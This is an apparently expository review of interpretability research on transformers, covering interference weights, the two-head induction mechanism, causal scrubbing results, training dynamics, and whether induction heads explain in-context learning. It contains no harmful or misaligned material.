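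The method still describes a substitute for the model. With its transcoder in place of the MLP layers, an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. The graphs for single prompts add the transcoder's errors back in, so the substitute's output matches the model's exactly, but its mechanisms may differ. Predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonably good one layer later but got much worse over several layers. The first version also left out the QK side, so it traced what attention moved but not why a head attended where it did. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

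### Interference weights

Attribution graphs explain one prompt at a time, so it would be more useful to interpret the virtual weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found these weights harder to interpret than the graphs. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains why. If the residual stream stores more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions overlap, and the overlaps create virtual weights that serve no purpose.

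Suppose five features share a stream of two dimensions, spaced evenly around a circle, and a later layer only has to recover each one. The virtual weight from each feature to its own copy is 1. Neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart, so each feature also has a virtual weight of 0.31 to the copies of its two neighbours, and −0.81 to the other two. Recovering the features requires none of these extra connections. The table of virtual weights has 25 entries, but it has rank 2 because every connection passes through the same two dimensions, so training can't set the entries independently.

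Olah and colleagues call such entries interference weights. Discarding the small entries won't remove them, because interference weights and useful weights overlapped in size in the harder of the group's toy models. Two toy models trained from different random starting points tended to agree on the useful weights but not on the interference weights. Avoiding interference weights was the group's main reason for studying attribution graphs.

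In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. They expanded the model into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. On the direct path from tokens to logits, the largest weight from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse.

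Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the output, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was roughly a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because the effects of other paths outweigh it. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size revealed plausible capitalised endings, including the "E" that completes "ACETYLCHOLINE". Large weights aren't always misleading, though, since the largest ones for a feature that responds to Chinese text sensibly predicted pieces of Chinese characters.

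One of their features shows the cancellation from the start of this section in a trained model. The feature responds to line breaks in code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, and read alone they would wrongly suggest that the feature depends on where the line break is. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, so their total is roughly constant.

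Filtering helped less than the researchers had hoped. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1, but the remaining 15% still amounts to around 50 million weights for a one-layer model. From a sample, the researchers estimated that 2.4% of the weights could supply 90% of the total helpfulness, but even this is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that solving the problem requires a different set of features, in which most connections really are unnecessary, rather than a better filter.

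Researchers can also discourage unwanted connections during training. *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes transcoders in which two features are either connected or not, so researchers don't need to choose a cutoff afterwards. But fewer connections don't guarantee a correct explanation. Turner and colleagues cite a related experiment on transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, in which the extracted circuits were small and readable but could misrepresent what the model computed.

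## The induction head as a two-head mechanism

An induction head continues text that has appeared before. If the current token occurred earlier, the head attends to the token that followed it and raises that token's logit. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in the second layer of their two-layer models and explained them by K-composition with a first-layer head. A head that continues repeated text by a specified mechanism like this one is a mechanistic induction head. Another head could behave the same way for a different reason, so observing the behavior is not enough to establish the mechanism.

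### From "urs" to "ley"

The usual example is the name "Dursley" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The tokenizer splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose the text is a start marker followed by "D urs ley D urs", and the model has to predict the next token.

In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. At "ley", it adds a vector to the residual stream that marks "urs" as the previous token. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "urs" forms its query from "urs" and compares it with keys formed from these vectors. In this example, we assume that a matching key scores 5 and every other key scores 0.

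| Position | Token | Mark from the first head | Score from the second "urs" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | D | preceded by the start marker | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | urs | preceded by D | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | ley | preceded by urs | 5 | 0.967 |
| 5 | D | preceded by ley | 0 | 0.007 |
| 6 | urs | preceded by D | 0 | 0.007 |

If attending fully to a token raises that token's logit by 8, the head adds about 7.7 to "ley" and about 0.1 each to "D" and "urs".

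Write $h_1$ for the previous-token head and $h_2$ for the induction head. If $h_1$ attends only to the previous token, and we leave out normalisation, it adds the following term to the score for position $i$ attending to position $j$:

$$t_i^\top \left( W_E^\top W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E \right) t_{j-1}.$$

In K-composition, the first head's output enters the second head's key, so the term contains $t_{j-1}$, the token before the attended position, instead of $t_j$. QK matching requires the entries of the matrix in brackets to be largest where the row and column tokens are the same. OV copying happens afterwards, when the circuit $W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_E$ acts on $t_j$ and raises the logit of "ley".

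Without the shift by one position, the head would find the first "urs" and predict another "urs". When the current token has no earlier copy, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the start marker and do nothing.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two attention layers with one head each, and no MLP layers, are enough for this task. The first head can work from relative position alone and the second from content alone.

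### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at "ley" depends only on "ley" and its position, so the head can't detect whether "urs" came before it. The head can still learn from training data that "ley" often follows "urs", and make "ley" more likely after "urs" if "ley" has already appeared in the text. This is a skip-trigram, and it fails for pairings that weren't in the training data. For example, the correct next token is x after "A x B y A" and y after "A y B x A". But the two texts contain the same tokens and end in the same one, so a one-layer model without position information must make the same prediction for both. Position information helps only if the position of the earlier A is predictable.

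Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer to do the task. Their proof uses communication complexity, the study of how much information two people must exchange to compute something together.

In rough outline, suppose every second token in a text is a 0 or a 1. One person knows these bits, and another knows the remaining tokens, which are blanks except for two markers, one somewhere in the text and one at the end. The correct prediction is the bit that followed the first marker. In a one-layer model, the keys and values of the bits don't depend on where that marker is, so the first person can add up the bits' contributions to each head and pass only the totals to the second. Since the first marker could be anywhere, these totals must contain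 enough information to recover every bit.

For a model with 12 heads of 64 dimensions, the totals for each head are 64 numbers for the weighted values and one for the total weight. At 16 bits per number, that is 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits. The argument therefore rules out a one-layer model of that size only for texts longer than about 25,000 tokens. The 2021 models read at most 2,048 tokens, so the argument doesn't rule out that one layer could have been enough for them. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) also states the limit in terms of length, saying that a one-layer model whose size doesn't grow with the text can't solve the task.

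Training experiments give more direct evidence about small models. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained attention-only models with one, two and three layers, each with 16 heads of 32 dimensions. They tested the models on 256 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The one-layer models gained almost nothing from the repetition, while the deeper ones abruptly learned to use it after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps.

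### The evidence from 2021

Elhage and colleagues first saw second-layer heads attending to earlier instances of the token that came next. Because attention patterns on a single famous paragraph can't establish how a head behaves in general, they also drew tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. Statistics about which words usually follow each other don't help with such a text, but the heads still attended to the token after the previous copy of the current token. This is good evidence that the heads respond to repetition itself, though it doesn't show how they find the right position.

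Elhage and colleagues tested this mechanism by examining the weights. If the mechanism is right, the bracketed matrix above should match tokens with themselves, and the OV circuit should copy them. They applied their eigenvalue test for copying to both matrices. For every induction head in the model, the eigenvalues of both were overwhelmingly positive.

They acknowledged that this test might look circular, since they had selected these heads for their large K-composition and were now testing the K-composition term. They answered that a large term need not have positive eigenvalues, and that the selection did not favour positive OV circuits either. This answer holds up well because composition scores have no sign, so a head that attends away from matching tokens could score as high as one that attends to them.

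The bug in the composition scores complicates the reply slightly, because the faulty calculation favoured pairs of heads that already met part of the requirement for matching. But the calculation ignored signs and didn't involve the later head's OV matrix. The positive eigenvalues are therefore still evidence that the weights suit the proposed mechanism, though they don't measure how much of the heads' contribution to predictions depends on that mechanism.

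### Longer prefixes and pointer arithmetic

A head that matches only one token often finds several candidates. Suppose the text also contains "nursery", split into "n", "urs" and "ery". At the second "D urs", the minimal mechanism gives "ley" and "ery" the same score. If a match on the token before "urs" adds 3 to the score, "ley" rises to 8 and "ery" stays at 5, so "ley" gets 95% of the attention that the two share.

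Matching two tokens takes more composition. The second "urs" must carry information about the "D" before it, which requires Q-composition with a previous-token head. "Ley" must carry information about the token two places back, which requires K-composition with a head that attends further back. Elhage and colleagues reported that some two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends a little beyond the previous token, presumably for this purpose. Theoretical work calls a head that matches the last $k$ tokens a $k$th-order induction head. An earlier construction used three layers with one head each for any $k$, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough.

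Pointer arithmetic is a different algorithm with the same result. Models such as GPT-2 can use it because they add position vectors to the stream, and these can serve as addresses. At the second "urs" in the table, a first-layer head could attend to the first "urs" and copy its position, 3. The later head could then change the 3 to 4 in its query, attend to that position and copy "ley". This is Q-composition, because the first head affects the later head's query, and it needs no previous-token head.

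The later head's attention pattern alone would not distinguish the two algorithms, because the head attends to "ley" in both. Elhage and colleagues could rule out pointer arithmetic in their own models because those models keep position information out of the residual stream. Rotary position embeddings also keep it out.

### How much of the loss the mechanism explains

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test such explanations quantitatively. An explanation implies that some activations don't matter for a behaviour. Researchers replace those activations with ones from a different text. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

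In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood researchers applied the method to an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads each. From attention patterns, they identified one previous-token head and two induction heads. They measured the loss only after tokens for which repetition is especially informative, where it was normally 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when they gave the two induction heads input from a different text. Each explanation's score is the share of this 0.053 increase that disappears when only the inputs it names come from the original text.

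The simple explanation, as in the "Dursley" example, was that induction heads take their values and queries from the current token's embedding, and their keys from the previous token through the previous-token head. The researchers tested these three claims separately and together, then refined the explanation five times.

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
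| Simple | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1: also includes the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2: as 1, but queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3: as 2, but the previous-token head and three others run normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4: as 2, but for queries, those three others count as attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
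| 5: as 4, with a rule for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple explanation did worst on queries. First-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which adds a transformed version of it to the stream. The induction heads seem to have adapted to this mixture, and the embedding alone is a poor substitute. Three first-layer heads also attended to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer of this model, that has the same effect as attending to the current token itself, because the copies share an embedding and positions don't affect the values. This is why the fourth explanation could replace the three heads' varied patterns with a simple rule and lose little.

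The previous-token head wasn't perfectly regular either. In "I've", where the tokenizer splits the apostrophe into two tokens, it attended from "ve" back to "I". After "a" or "an" it tended to attend two tokens back, and at a full stop it often attended to the full stop itself.

The 35% figure is strong evidence against the view that these induction heads depend on one previous-token head and nothing else. Few specialists would have been surprised by it, since some of the researchers behind Anthropic's later paper on induction heads guessed it roughly right when Redwood asked them. The figure doesn't mean that the two-head mechanism produces 35% of the heads' effect. Scrubbing replaces the missing inputs with information about an unrelated text, which can push the heads toward wrong predictions, and the measure can go below zero or above 100%.

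The refined explanations all keep the basic steps of marking, matching and copying, and add further inputs to the queries and keys. The 89% therefore supports the mechanism as the core of what these heads do. But the researchers refined their explanations based on what failed on this one model, so the final version still needs to be tested on other models to confirm it. The share recovered is also lower when the loss includes all tokens.

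### How training assembles the mechanism

Neither half of the mechanism seems useful without the other, so it is puzzling that gradual training produces it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a two-layer model with one head per layer. The model reads a list of item–label pairs followed by one of the items, and has to give that item's label.

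They first trained an ordinary attention-only transformer on this task and expressed its weights in terms of tokens and positions. Each layer had one simple, dominant pattern. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second matched the current token with what the first had retrieved, and the output layer returned the token that the second retrieved.

For the theory, they used a simplified model with vectors of length $D$ and $28D^2$ parameters. They proved that if all weights start at zero and the data favours no direction, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of $D$. In practice, three of the 19 numbers accounted for the induction head:

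- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$ makes the final item match the item that each label has retrieved.
- $\gamma$ copies the retrieved label to the output.

When the researchers let only these three change, the induction head formed in almost the same way, and slightly sooner.

During training, the three numbers grow in the reverse of the order in which the model uses them. At first, both heads spread their attention evenly, so the second head returns an average of the whole list. This average contains the correct label, so copying from it slightly improves the prediction, and $\gamma$ grows first. The first head also returns averages. The first item makes up half of the average at the first label, but only a quarter at the second. Each item therefore has a larger share at its own label than at any other, and this small difference makes $\beta$ grow next. Once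 the model can match and copy, better attention to the previous token immediately improves its predictions, and $\alpha$ grows quickly.

Each part is therefore slightly useful before the next one exists, which partly resolves the puzzle. Muşat and colleagues also proved that the total time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the number of pairs, so doubling the number of pairs makes it take about four times as long. The proof requires further assumptions, including that the inputs are perfectly perpendicular and that the final item always comes from the last pair. It is uncertain how well the result describes language model training.

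A model can also memorise common pairs instead of looking them up in the text. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, added this possibility and found that memorisation comes first and slows the induction head down. Let $f_r$ be the share of tokens too rare to memorise and $f_v$ the share of common tokens that appear with an unusual partner. Memorisation multiplies the gradient that drives the induction head by approximately

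$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v.$$

If both shares are 10%, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. By contrast, if the relevant pair appears $b$ times in a long list, the gradient is about $b$ times as large.

Musat and colleagues also trained models with three layers of one head each. Any two of the layers could supply the two heads, and which two did depended on the random starting weights. In deeper models trained on a related task with two successive lookups, they found connections that weren't necessary but slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens, much like the additional inputs in Redwood's model.

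### Induction in both directions

Catruna and Radoi looked for the mechanism in masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens and can attend to tokens on both sides. If "D urs ley" appears in one part of the text and "D [mask] ley" in another, the model can identify the missing token from either neighbour, whether the complete copy comes before or after the mask.

The score was how much a second copy in the text raised the log-probability of the correct token. The two-layer models gained about the same whether the complete copy came first (4.13) or second (4.07). In the first layer, one head mainly attended to the previous token and another to the next token. A group of second-layer heads used the information from these two heads to find the missing token in the other copy.

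An induction head usually forms its query from the current token. Here that token is a mask, which has the same embedding everywhere, so the query must come from what the first-layer heads have written about the neighbouring tokens. The previous-token head writes "preceded by D" at both "[mask]" and the original "urs". The later head matches these two marks, so it uses Q-composition as well as K-composition.

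To check this, Catruna and Radoi split the attention score from the mask to the original token into one part for each pair of query source and key source. In every induction head they selected, across six models, the largest part was the one where a single first-layer head was the source of both the query and the key. This part was between 2.7 and 8.3, while every other part was below 2.4. Because the softmax exponentiates scores, adding 2.7 to a position's score multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 15, and adding 8.3 multiplies it by about 4,000.

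Removing heads had effects consistent with the weights. The two-layer models prepared for this analysis scored 3.5 to 3.9. Removing the previous-token head lowered the score by 2.1 to 2.5, and removing the next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1. On prompts written so that the left neighbour pointed to one answer and the right neighbour to another, the models gave both answers similar probabilities. Removing either first-layer head shifted the prediction towards the answer that the other head supported.

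When the only visible tokens near the mask were the four to its left, the two-layer diffusion model scored 2.23 on induction, compared with 3.46 for an ordinary language model of the same design. The diffusion models did better only when neighbours on both sides were visible, where they scored 4.39.

The weights, attention patterns and ablations all support the mechanism, which makes the evidence unusually complete. However, the models were small and had no MLP layers, and for the weight analysis the researchers removed layer normalisation and briefly retrained the models. The results also show that K-composition with a previous-token head is too narrow as a general definition of induction. Marking, matching and copying also apply to diffusion models, but the marks may come from either side, and the query may depend on them as much as the key does.

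### Can one head match and copy every token?

The idealised mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, but no real head can match or copy every token exactly. A perfect matching matrix would give the same nonzero score to every pair of identical tokens and zero to every other pair. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that matrix has rank 50,000, while a head of 64 dimensions is limited to rank 64. The same limit applies to copying.

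This is less serious for matching than it sounds, because the correct position only has to score well above the others. Suppose the head represents each token by a random vector of length 1 in 64 dimensions. A token's dot product with itself is 1. Its dot product with another token is typically about 0.1 in size, and even the most similar of the 50,000 others reaches about 0.5. If the head multiplies these numbers by 10, a single correct match among 1,000 other tokens gets about 90% of the attention.

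Copying is harder than matching because a false match can attract attention only if a similar token is in the text, whereas every entry in the vocabulary is a candidate for the prediction. The stream at "ley" also has to hold the token itself, the mark for "urs" and whatever other layers have written there. The simplified model of Muşat and colleagues avoids this crowding by storing each head's output in separate coordinates instead of adding it to the stream, so its success doesn't refute the objection.

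For a single induction head, "copies the next token" describes a strong tendency with many exceptions. Catruna and Radoi measured copying over the full vocabulary for one of their induction heads, which had 32 dimensions. Attending to a token generally raised that token's logit, but made it the highest logit for only about one in five tokens. Each of their models had four or five induction heads, which may partly correct one another's errors, so the whole model could copy more accurately than this head does.

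## The induction head as a behaviour, and the claim about in-context learning

Researchers could establish the two-head mechanism because their models were small and had no MLP layers. In 2022 they could not trace it through the weights of a large language model, so to study induction heads in one, they needed a definition they could check by running the model. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head purely by what it does with repeated random tokens. The paper acknowledges that the Anthropic group had been "a bit vague on the exact definition" in 2021, when the group gave the name to heads that shared a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms.

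### Prefix matching and copying

A head counts as an induction head under the new definition if it has two properties when the model reads a random sequence that repeats:

- **Prefix matching:** the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, or of the last few tokens.
- **Copying:** the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

A head with both properties is a behavioural induction head, whatever its mechanism. The tokens are random, as in the 2021 experiments, so that the head can use only the repetition.

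The published wording of prefix matching is confusing. Olsson and colleagues write that the head attends to tokens that "were followed by" the current token, which is backwards. In "D urs ley D urs", the head at the second "urs" attends to "ley", and "urs" came before "ley". The original wording was right, and a correction in September 2022 reversed it. Later papers generally state the property the right way round. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, use a sequence of $s$ random tokens, $r_1 \dots r_s$, followed by a second copy that stops one token short. The score is

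$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}.$$

Position $s+i$ holds the second copy of $r_i$, and position $i+1$ holds the token that followed the first copy. In "D urs ley D urs", $s$ is 3 and the sum has two terms. If the second "D" puts 0.7 of its attention on the first "urs", and the second "urs" puts 0.9 on "ley", the score is 0.8. Şahin and colleagues used 25 tokens and averaged over 1,000 sequences. Olsson and colleagues also used 25 tokens, but repeated them four times and averaged over 10 sequences. With four copies, a head may divide its attention among several correct matches, so scores from the two tests aren't strictly comparable.

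The copying score uses 25 random tokens without repetition. Olsson and colleagues multiplied the head's output by the unembedding matrix to get its direct effect on every logit, subtracted the mean, and set negative values to zero. They then calculated the attended token's share of the remaining increase across all the tokens in the sample, and rescaled that share to run from −1 to 1. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the head changes their logits by 4, 1 and −2. Subtracting the mean of 1 gives 3, 0 and −3, and setting the negative value to zero gives 3, 0 and 0. If the head was attending to the first token, that token has all of the remaining increase, so the head gets the maximum score of 1.

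This score counts only direct effects, so it can miss a head whose output matters mainly to later layers. Such heads may be common in large models. The induction heads were in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but in models with 24 and 40 layers most of them were in the first half, with many layers after them.

Both scores vary continuously, so no natural cutoff separates induction heads from other heads, though Olsson and colleagues found a clear group that scored far above chance. In their small attention-only models, the copying score agreed well with the eigenvalue test for copying, which uses the weights. The prefix-matching score agreed well with a similar measure of how well the QK circuit matches tokens through previous-token heads. The behavioural and mechanistic definitions therefore select much the same heads in those models, but Olsson and colleagues had no such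 check for models with MLP layers.

### Why the two definitions get confused

A mechanistic induction head is also a behavioural one, but the reverse isn't always true. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some heads in GPT-2 pass the behavioural test by using pointer arithmetic, without a previous-token head.

The two definitions also rest on different evidence. The evidence for the two-head mechanism comes from small attention-only models, whereas the claim that induction heads matter in large models depends on heads chosen by their scores. Neither Anthropic paper showed that the two-head mechanism is at work in large models and explains most of their in-context learning. Readers could easily think otherwise, because introductions to the subject often describe the mechanism first and then add that induction heads may account for most in-context learning. Redwood's causal scrubbing experiments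 showed that the simple mechanism was incomplete even for a two-layer model, so a high score on random tokens is weak grounds for assuming that the mechanism explains a head in the 28th layer of a 10-billion-parameter model.

Another problem is that a head may behave differently on random tokens than on natural text. Natural text contains grammar, topics, names and many other regularities that a head could use. In a random sequence, repetition is almost the only regularity that helps prediction, so a head that does something complicated in natural text might fall back on induction in the test.

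Olsson and colleagues reported heads that fit this description. They examined three heads in a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, all of which passed their test:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score | What it does on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying head | 0.75 | 0.89 | repeats earlier names and phrases |
| Translation head | 0.85 | 0.20 | attends to the matching next word in another language |
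| Pattern-matching head | 0.94 | 0.69 | finds earlier examples of the same category |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested the third head on lines such as "April fish: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon after "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish" and ignored a line that paired a colour with "bird". On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. It had the highest prefix-matching score of the three heads, but nobody could have predicted this behaviour from that score.

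Olsson and colleagues took these heads as a sign that induction heads are more general than their definition. Literal copying might be a special case of a "fuzzy" rule that matches similar items instead of identical ones, just as translating English into English would be copying. This interpretation is compatible with the fallback objection. In either case, the test identifies heads that respond to context but doesn't show what they mainly do.

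Even a head in a two-layer model does more than the definition requires. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing an induction head's attention scores with a simple rule that attends to the first token and to exact matches for the current token. This recovered about 65% of the increase in loss that removing the head would cause. Including matches on two tokens recovered another 10%.

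Two heads that score high on both prefix matching and copying can behave very differently. GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification, which picks "Mary" in the sentence about John and Mary, includes four heads that are in the model's top tenth on both scores. Two of them are "name movers" in layer 9, which attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. The other two, in layers 5 and 6, are the ones that "Interpretability in the Wild" calls induction heads. The copying score measures a head's direct effect on the logits, but these two affect the prediction mainly through other heads. Intermediate heads use their output to steer the name movers away from "John".

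Induction scores can also miss heads that use context. Participants in a Redwood training programme replaced the distant part of a head's input with unrelated text and measured how much the model's loss rose. In GPT-2 Small they found heads that depended strongly on distant context but had low induction scores. They didn't know what those heads were doing. Some may perform a kind of induction that appears on natural text but not on random tokens.

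Nanda's glossary calls the mechanism an "induction circuit" and keeps "induction head" for the behaviour. This is sensible because the mechanism involves at least two heads and the behavioural test applies to one. But the distinction only helps if writers also separate evidence for the mechanism from evidence for the behaviour. Şahin and colleagues use "induction circuit" for the mechanism, but they write that the 2022 paper identified induction circuits as a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning, although its evidence about large models came from heads identified by their behaviour.

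Crosbie and Shutova (2024) are more careful in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They explain in a footnote that they mean behavioural induction heads, and that identifying a true induction head would require mechanistic verification. Even so, they select heads by prefix matching alone, which is only half of the behavioural definition.

### Semantic, statistical and other induction heads

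Later papers extended the name to several related behaviours, and to a problem that involves no particular head:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Semantic induction head | A head that attends to one member of a relation between words and raises the logit of the other member. |
| Concept induction head | A head that copies a word or its meaning as a unit, even if the word has several tokens. |
| Symbolic induction head | A head that continues a pattern of abstract variables, such as "A B A", whatever tokens fill the places. |
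| n-gram head | A head that matches several preceding tokens and finds what followed them. |
| Statistical induction head | A head that predicts each token in proportion to how often it has followed the current token in the text. |
| Induction heads task | The problem of giving the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. |

The n-gram and statistical versions remain close to the original. If "A" has been followed by "B" three times and by "C" once, an induction head that attends equally to all four matches already gives "B" three times as much weight as "C". A semantic induction head differs more from the original, because the related word need not have appeared in the text. The head gets the relation from its weights, so it doesn't have to perform induction over the context.

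In the phrase "induction heads task", "induction heads" refers to a problem, as in the proof by Sanford and colleagues about one-layer transformers. Researchers also use the task to test state-space models, which carry a fixed-size summary of the text forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. A state-space model without attention has no heads, so its success at the task shows that it can look up repeated tokens without an induction head.

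Heads for different kinds of induction may also coexist in one model. Şahin and colleagues report that Feucht and others (2025) found concept induction circuits alongside the traditional kind, and that the concept circuits mattered more for tasks such as translation. This complicates the 2022 account, in which the same heads copy literally and translate. A single head can do both, as the translation head shows, but the heads that score highest on random tokens may not contribute most to translation.

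Some heads, called anti-induction heads, attend to the token an induction head would copy but make it less likely. They can score very high on prefix matching, and only the copying test excludes them from the 2022 definition. A study that measures prefix matching alone may therefore group together heads with opposite effects.

### Two measures of in-context learning

"In-context learning" also has two definitions. The better-known one, few-shot learning, comes from the GPT-3 paper, which measured how well the model did on a new case of a task when its prompt included a few examples. The other, from research on scaling laws, is the fall in a model's loss from the start of a text to its later parts. Olsson and colleagues chose the second definition because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, though they admitted that it can't isolate particular abilities.

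"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, averaged over many texts. After the early part of training, the loss was about 0.4 lower at token 500 than at token 50. Since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$, the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The choice of positions was somewhat arbitrary, but other choices gave similar results.

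Olsson and colleagues found that this difference in loss was nearly the same in a tiny two-layer model and in a model with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted every position better, but gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The GPT-3 paper showed that few-shot ability, by contrast, grows with model size, so a measure that is almost constant across this range must leave out much of what people usually mean by in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that the same fall in loss may be harder for a large model to achieve, because it starts from a lower loss. This may partly explain the result, but they still found it mysterious that the two effects should balance so exactly.

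The difference can also grow when a model gets worse. For example, if damage to a model raises its loss from 4.0 to 4.3 at token 50 and from 3.6 to 3.7 at token 500, both predictions are worse, but the measured in-context learning increases from 0.4 to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most of the heads that were not induction heads increased in-context learning by this measure, probably because the remaining heads could still use repetition to predict some of the tokens that the damaged model would otherwise have missed.

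### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues hypothesised that induction heads, including fuzzy ones, might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. They studied 34 models throughout training and removed individual heads more than 50,000 times.

The first evidence was that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In-context learning was measured as the fall in loss from token 50 to token 500, which grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in this window and then stayed there. The training loss also had a visible bump in the same window. This happened in every model with more than one layer. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

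The changes in individual predictions also looked like induction. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" where it had already appeared, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

Over three-quarters of the final in-context learning formed in this window, but induction heads may not be responsible for all of it, since some other change may have produced both. Olsson and colleagues suggested that models might learn at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so the match in timing is weaker evidence than it would be with more snapshots.

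They tested the connection by changing the architecture. In the "smeared key" models, each head could mix the key at a position with the key before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}.$$

Each head learns one number, $\alpha$, which $\sigma$ turns into a proportion between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha) = 0.3$, the new key at "ley" is 30% its original key and 70% the key for "urs". A single head can then find "ley" by matching "urs", without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lacked, and two-layer models with the change developed it earlier.

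This experiment also helps address the suspected common cause. A one-layer model can't combine heads in different layers, so its gain must have come from something that smeared keys make possible within one layer, and induction is the obvious candidate. Induction is therefore probably enough to produce the sudden improvement, but larger models could have additional mechanisms.

The strongest evidence came from removing heads. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed when they removed a head, so the test did not count how a previous-token head helps an induction head attend to the right place. For small models with MLP layers, they considered the results only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning, because later layers can respond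 to a removal in complicated ways.

They had no such experiments on their large models. Testing every head costs roughly $N^{1.33}$ for a model with $N$ parameters, because a larger model has more heads and each test takes longer. A model a thousand times larger would therefore cost about ten thousand times as much to test. Their own grades for the evidence reflect this gap:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
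|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The grades seem fair for the loss-based definition of in-context learning. But if the term means few-shot learning, "medium" is generous for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, since the direct evidence there was a handful of heads that behaved in interesting ways.

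### Removing heads from Llama and InternLM

Crosbie and Shutova tested few-shot learning directly in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix matching and removed the top 1% or 3%, which is about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads. To remove a head, they replaced its output with the head's average output over other texts. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

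In several tasks, the model had to label a pattern with a meaningless word. One required the answer "Foo" for letters that repeat in the form "X H X H" and "Bar" for random letters. Another required separating pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) from pairs such as "couch soldier" (furniture and a profession). The examples didn't share words with the new case, so matching identical tokens wasn't enough. The table shows accuracy in percent with ten examples, where guessing would give 50%.

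| Model and task | All heads | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

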